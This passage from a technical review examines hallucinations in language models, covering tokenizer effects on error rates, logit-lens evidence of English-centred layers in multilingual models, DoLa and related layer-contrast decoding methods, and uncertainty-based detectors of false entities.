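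Thoresen and Smart warn that extra tokens can inflate token-level hallucination rates. This doesn't happen if the tokenizer splits all words more finely by the same factor, because the false tokens and the total then grow together. It does happen when false words break into more pieces than correct ones. This invented example has a ten-word answer with one false name:

| Tokenizer | Five function words | Four correct content words | One false name | Hallucination rate (per token) |
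|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps most words whole | 5 tokens | 4 tokens | 2 tokens | 18% |
| Splits every word twice as finely | 10 | 8 | 4 | 18% |
| Splits only content words, three times as finely | 5 | 12 | 6 | 26% |

The last row is the most likely problem in practice, since very common words tend to be single tokens while names are split into several. It would also exaggerate the difference between content and function words within a language.

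False alarms, by contrast, become more likely in an answer when it is split into more tokens, even if the rate per token stays the same. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, independently of each other, a correct answer of 10 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false alarm. The same answer split into 20 tokens has about an 18% chance.

Claims are a safer unit than words, tokens or characters for comparing languages, because "Soyinka was born in Abeokuta" makes the same claim when translated into Turkish. But a person or program still has to divide the text into claims consistently, and Chataigner and colleagues' program didn't always do so.

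Language also affects how confident a model appears. Alansari and colleagues compared six models in Arabic and English. They found that token probabilities were systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic, which they attribute to its complex word forms. A probability low enough to suggest doubt in English may therefore be normal for a correct Arabic word.

### Do the layers work the same way in other languages?

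Gupta and colleagues measured first-arrival layers using English text. Researchers studying multilingual models have mostly examined instead whether a model goes through English on the way to another language. Wendler and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on tasks with one-word answers. According to Schut and colleagues' summary of the result, the middle layers represent concepts in a way that isn't tied to any one language but is closer to English than to the others.

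Schut and colleagues extended this to whole sentences, which let them compare parts of speech. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the start of a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. Before the model produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, the logit lens showed the English words *water*, *lake* and *sun* in earlier layers. For *du* and *le*, it showed no English equivalent.

Four models then wrote 720 sentences each in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word, GPT-4o judged whether an English translation or close synonym appeared among the tokens decoded from earlier layers. In Mandarin, this was true of 41% of words for Aya 23 and 71% for Gemma 2, with Llama and Mixtral in between. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but determiners, prepositions and conjunctions seldom did in Aya and Llama, the two models that relied least on English.

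This may mean that content words need an extra step in languages other than English. If a model selects *water* and then translates it into *eau*, the French word can't rank first until the translation is done. A function word that skips this step could rank first earlier, so the depth gap between the two kinds of word might be wider in French than in English. The model could also make a mistake during the translation.

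There are several reasons for caution. Schut and colleagues recorded whether an English word appeared, not the layer at which the final word ranked first. Some function words have no simple English equivalent (*du* means "of the"), so the test may miss them. In one Dutch example, the pronoun for "they" also appeared in English first, so the division isn't perfect. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers.

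Schut and colleagues found firmer evidence that the English-like representations matter by changing the models' internal states. They added a vector for a topic, such as animals, and checked whether the model then used the target word. When the model was writing in French or Dutch, vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the language it was writing.

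Schut and colleagues applied causal tracing to prompts about national capitals and found that roughly the same layers were important for recalling the fact in each language they tested. They also blended the internal vectors for the same prompt in two languages, such as "The capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch. Blending mainly changed the language of the answer, and accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages. The models therefore seem to use a shared representation of the fact for both languages.

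According to Schut and colleagues, Fierro and colleagues (2025) found that models gather details about a subject in much the same way in any language, but that how they extract the answer depends on the language. A model could therefore learn a fact from English text but fail to produce it in Swahili. This would fit Chataigner and colleagues' finding that, when they asked for biographies in a low-resource language, writing the prompt itself in English raised the share of supported claims from 47.6% to 56.9%. But English prompts also produced more answers in the wrong language, which the researchers discarded, so the two sets of biographies may not be fully comparable.

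If a model stores a fact once for all languages, the fact's frequency should count mentions in every language. Most of the 485 people in the biographies are well documented in English, so a lower score in Swahili would then suggest trouble recalling or expressing facts more than a lack of knowledge. But the evidence for shared facts comes from national capitals, which are very common in training data, and it may not apply to facts that only a few Icelandic newspapers have reported.

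## Can layer depth and word frequency help to detect or reduce errors?

Layer depth and word frequency both help a little, but neither reliably separates true facts from false ones. DoLa, a method that compares a model's layers, improved the 2023 LLaMA models but often makes newer chat models less accurate. Correcting for word frequency and word type makes false words easier to find, though much of that improvement may come from ignoring function words.

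### How DoLa works

If late layers add facts, the words that gain the most probability in those layers should be the factual ones. Chuang and colleagues built DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") on this idea. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. It uses the logit lens to read a prediction from every second layer in a chosen range, such as the upper half of the model.
2. It picks the layer M whose prediction has the highest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final layer's.
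3. It discards every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the final layer's top token.
4. It scores each remaining token by subtracting its log-probability at layer M from its log-probability at the final layer, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax.

For a token x that survives step 3:

score(x) = log q_final(x) − log q_M(x)

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia. *Seattle* is a plausible answer at every layer, while *Olympia* gains probability in the later ones. The probabilities here are invented:

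| Token | Layer M | Final layer | Final ÷ layer M | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seattle* | 45% | 50% | 1.1 | 12% |
| *Olympia* | 5% | 40% | 8 | 88% |
| *Tacoma* | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | discarded |

Ordinary decoding would choose *Seattle*, but DoLa chooses *Olympia* because its probability rose eightfold. The probability of *Tacoma* rose even more, and it would have been chosen without step 3, which in this case discards any word with a probability below 5%.

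Step 3 also keeps DoLa from replacing function words that the final layer predicts with high confidence. If the final layer gives *of* a probability of 95% after "Lagos was the capital", no other token can reach the 9.5% threshold. DoLa therefore outputs *of*, even if the word's probability barely changed between the layers.

DoLa's formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so it promotes a false answer if that answer gains the most probability in the late layers. This could happen often, since wrong answers surfaced in very late layers in Jiang and colleagues' logit-lens results.

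### Results on older and newer models

The FACTOR benchmark tests whether a model gives the true continuation of a passage a higher probability than three false ones. On the Wikipedia passages, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 58.6% to 62.2%, but LLaMA-65B's by only 0.2 points. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, from 31.6% to 20.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

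The largest reported gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points in all four LLaMA sizes. In LLaMA-33B, however, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The share that were both truthful and informative still rose because the model replied "I have no comment" to 8% of the questions instead of 38%, and the benchmark counts that reply as truthful but uninformative.

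Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether DoLa still works. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reran it on ten models with multiple-choice tests. Three other studies had chat models write their own answers: *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) and *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026).

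| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | 63.9% | 67.4% | Sakai and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | 52.4% | 40.4% | Sakai and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 67.0% | 67.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FreshQA (includes recent events) | 30.0% | 16.8% | Ryu and colleagues |
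| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA (truthful and informative) | 61.0% | 60.0% | Sun |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FActScore (biographies) | 40.7% | 28.6% | Ryu and colleagues |

DoLa still helps when a model only has to rank given answers, and it improved eight of Sakai and colleagues' ten models on the Wikipedia passages. Most of the benefit disappears when chat models write their own answers. Sun tried seven layer settings, and the table shows the best. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its score by 12 points on the same 200 questions.

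Small differences in these tests mean little, partly because scores can depend on which model judges the answers. Sun had several models judge the same answers to TruthfulQA, including answers that a model had revised after criticising its own first attempt. Revision raised the score by 3.1 points with a Llama judge and lowered it by 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. Another reason for caution is that Ryu and colleagues compared DoLa with their own method, which they may have tuned more carefully.

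The newer studies date from 2025 and 2026, but the models in the table are from 2024. DoLa needs access to a model's internal layers, so outside researchers can't test it on the leading commercial models.

### Do the gains support the depth explanation?

Two of the 2023 results fit the depth explanation. First, the best layers to subtract for TruthfulQA were in the upper part of all four LLaMA models, as we would expect if short factual answers depend on late layers. Second, when Chuang and colleagues picked the layer at random, accuracy on FACTOR fell below that of ordinary decoding in three of the four models.

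Other results fit this explanation less well. Subtracting layer 0, the starting vector, worked nearly as well as full DoLa on several TruthfulQA scores. On the multiple-choice score that requires ranking a true answer first, LLaMA-7B rose from 25.6% to 31.6% with layer 0 and to 32.2% with full DoLa. Layer 0 represents only the current word, so subtracting it removes what that word alone suggests and keeps everything the other layers added. A gain from this doesn't show that the facts emerged in the late layers.

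For FACTOR, the best layers to subtract were low. Chuang and colleagues think this is because FACTOR's continuations are whole sentences with many non-factual words, which don't need a contrast with higher layers. This is plausible, but it means the method can succeed whether the best layers are high or low. A single fixed layer, chosen on separate questions, also did slightly better than DoLa in most FACTOR tests, so the success on FACTOR didn't depend on finding the right layer for each word. The chosen layers were all between 2 and 10.

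The difference between the two benchmarks isn't consistent across models either. In the rerun by Sakai and colleagues, five of the ten models did best with high layers for TruthfulQA and low layers for FACTOR. LLaMA-3.1-8B did best with the opposite arrangement, and the other four used the same half of the model for both benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues found a more basic problem with DoLa in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method is meant to choose a different layer for each token, but it kept choosing the lowest layer available, whether or not the token carried a fact. When it could choose from the upper half of the model's layers, it chose layer 16.

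The predictions DoLa subtracted were also almost uniform. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, their average entropy was 16.95 bits. The maximum for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, when every token is equally likely, is 16.97 bits. Subtracting the same amount from every token leaves their order unchanged, so DoLa could hardly correct a fact this way.

DoLa's gains show that comparing an earlier layer's prediction with the final one can help some models choose a better answer, but they are weak evidence that models add factual information in late layers.

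### Later methods that compare layers

Yu and colleagues' own method, PruneCD, runs the model without a few of its layers, then subtracts this weakened model's prediction from the full model's. To choose which layers to skip, they removed one layer at a time and measured how much the TruthfulQA score fell. The weakened model's predictions contain much more information than those from DoLa's early layers. On average, 15.5 of the weakened model's 25 top-ranked tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early layers.

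But the better contrast raised accuracy on TriviaQA only from 67.0% to 67.5%. The share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 37% to 79%, partly because the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why it was uncertain. The scoring counts such an answer as both truthful and informative.

*Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that no single layer suits every token, so its method, END, tracks how each candidate token's probability grows across layers. In the comparison by Ryu and colleagues, END lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's exact-match score on TriviaQA from 35.7% to 24.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5's by only 2.3 points.

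Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, linked layers to the types of word in the prompt by stopping LLaMA 2-7B from attending to one type at a time and measuring its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Blocking function words reduced accuracy the least, and blocking punctuation in the early layers reduced it a lot. However, they counted the marker at the start of every text as punctuation, and models rely heavily on that marker whatever the text contains. The experiment also concerns the words a model reads, so it doesn't show which layers the model needs to write *the* or *1986*.

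### Detecting false words from a model's uncertainty

Another approach flags words to which the model assigns a low probability, without changing the text. Yeh and colleagues tested five uncertainty scores on HalluEntity, their set of labelled ChatGPT biographies. They used Llama3-8B to calculate each token's probability, so the scores measure how improbable ChatGPT's words are under Llama, not ChatGPT's own uncertainty.

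They compared the scores by AUROC, which here measures how often a false entity scores higher than a true one. If one false entity scores 4 and four true entities score 5, 1, 1 and 0, the false one scores higher than three of the four true ones, so the AUROC is 0.75.

| Score | AUROC | Flagged entities that were false | False entities that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
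| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

For each score, the last two columns use the threshold that best balanced the two measures. The likelihood score is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, and it did little better than guessing: 18% of the entities it flagged were false, compared with 15% of all entities. An informative word gets a low probability whether it is true or false, because many other words could have taken its place.

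Focus, a method from 2023, makes three changes to the usual scores. First, it corrects for word frequency by weighting each candidate's probability by its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is high for words found in few documents:

corrected p(x) = p(x) × IDF(x) / Σ p(v) × IDF(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. In this invented example, the text so far is "Soyinka was born in", and each candidate is a single token:

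| Candidate | Probability | IDF | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 60% | 0.1 | 2% |
| *Abeokuta* | 30% | 8 | 78% |
| *Lagos* | 10% | 6 | 20% |

Before the correction, *Abeokuta* looks doubtful because the sentence could have continued with *the*. The correction removes most of that doubt but keeps the doubt between the two cities, which is what matters for the fact.

Second, Focus adds the corrected token's negative log-probability to an entropy term, and gives a score of zero to everything except keywords, mainly names and other content words. Third, it passes on uncertainty by adding to each keyword's score 0.9 times an average of the earlier tokens' scores, weighted by the model's attention to them. This helped to catch "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" after the false "Ukrainian club", but also led to more false alarms towards the ends of sentences.

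Much of Focus's lead could come from the keyword filter, because false entities are mostly content words. If 90% of false entities and 40% of true ones contained a keyword, a detector that only flagged entities with keywords would have an AUROC of 0.75. None of the five scores is for such a detector, so we can't tell how much the frequency correction contributed. Focus also flagged many true names, such as the film title *A Bronx Tale*.

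If the filter explains most of the improvement, Focus should do less well at comparing whole answers, since nearly every answer contains keywords. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found this across 12 tasks. Focus averaged 0.392, compared with 0.385 for perplexity, which uses plain token probabilities.

### Confident errors in chat models

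All these scores depend on a model being less certain when it is wrong. That is less true after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of base and chat models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Mistral-7B gave 97 such answers before this training and 1,366 after it. Across the five pairs, the number rose 10- to 35-fold.

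These confident errors were most common on questions about less popular subjects. Base models usually gave low probabilities to wrong answers about these subjects, so their uncertainty could serve as a warning that a fact was rare, but this warning was often missing from the chat models.

Sampling several answers does little to separate a chat model's right answers from its wrong ones. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 for this task in base models but 0.51 in chat models, barely better than guessing. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a chat model had confidently got wrong, and 68% of these errors appeared in all ten.

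Layer depth didn't distinguish confident wrong answers from confident right ones either. With the logit lens, both settled in the last 15% of layers and took much the same path through the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues hadn't matched their answers for confidence, so their classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising uncertain answers.

Huang and colleagues also tried five methods, including DoLa, for reducing confident errors without retraining. None removed more than 8.3% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

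### Switching off layers to see which words need them

Ryu and colleagues measured how much each word depends on a group of layers by switching off part of the model. They set the output of the feed-forward networks in seven neighbouring layers to zero and recorded how far the token's log-probability fell:

signal = log P(token, full model) − log P(token, networks switched off)

A signal of zero means that the token didn't depend on those networks. To choose the layers, they used TriviaQA questions that each model had answered correctly and looked for the group whose removal hurt the answers most. This group was layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. They didn't test the first eight layers, which they expected to handle general language more than facts.

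They then compared four types of token in correct responses. The signal was high for answers, named entities and numbers, and close to zero for function words. The average gap between factual tokens and function words was 9.9 when they switched off feed-forward networks and 7.1 when they switched off attention. If the logarithms are natural, a signal of 9.9 means the token's probability fell by a factor of about 20,000.

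This is better evidence for the depth explanation than DoLa's gains, because it comes from changing the model and doesn't use a lens. The base-rate objection is also weaker here, as it was for the divergence measure. If the probability of *the* fell from 90% to a constant guess of 6%, the signal would be 2.7, not zero. So function words must keep most of their probability because the remaining networks can still predict them.

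Ryu and colleagues chose the layers for their effect on answers, so the finding that answers depended most on them is partly circular. Function words might depend more on other layers, including the first eight. The comparison also didn't match the words for frequency or predictability.

In wrong TruthfulQA answers, false tokens had abnormally high signals more often than the other tokens did. But those other tokens would include most of the function words, whose signals are near zero anyway, so it would be fairer to compare false names with true ones.

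The decoding method DESCAPE penalises a candidate when its signal is very high and rewards it when the signal is moderate. A small network estimates the signal, so the model doesn't have to run twice. In one example, Llama-3.1 had named Finland as the Northern European country with the best scores in the PISA school tests since 2015, and DESCAPE corrected the answer to Estonia.

The results vary a lot between models. On FActScore biographies, Llama-3.1's accuracy rose from 47.1% to 67.2%, but Mistral's rose by only 0.9 points and Qwen2.5's by 0.1. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that DESCAPE can penalise true words. It also doesn't distinguish a fact the model failed to recall from one it never learned, and if the model never learned the fact, there may be no true candidate to promote.

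### What does early exit risk?

If function words settle in early layers, early exit could save computation, because a model could skip the later layers for *the* and use every layer for *1986*. But the model might exit before it has recalled a fact and output the wrong token. It would then predict every later token from text that contains the error.

Available measurements suggest this risk is large when a model always exits at the same layer. Huang and colleagues examined confident answers and found that fewer than 25% of the predictions in the first 80% of layers matched the final one. In a 32-layer model, stopping at layer 25 would therefore change most of these answers. Yu and colleagues found nearly uniform predictions at layer 16, so stopping there would make the output almost random.

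Both studies read the layers with the logit lens, which understates how well early exit can work. A system designed for early exit can use an output step trained separately for each layer, as the tuned lens does. When Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, early exits matched the final prediction more often for function words than for content words.

A safer system would stop at an early layer only when that layer is confident in its prediction. In Huang and colleagues' results, when the model gave a confident wrong answer, the top candidate had almost no lead over the others until the late layers. A confidence rule would therefore probably have processed these tokens through to the last layer, which would avoid extra errors but save little time.

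A function word can also lead to a factual error if the model outputs it from too early a layer. After "Soyinka was born in", an early layer might predict *the* where the full model would have predicted *Abeokuta*. The sentence is still grammatical, but it now needs a different continuation, such as a decade or a region, which the model may get wrong.

None of these studies measured how often early exit makes a true answer false, or compared that rate between names and function words. A direct test would have a model write the same biographies with and without early exit and count the factual errors for each part of speech. If the depth explanation is right, names and dates should get worse long before *the* and *of* do.
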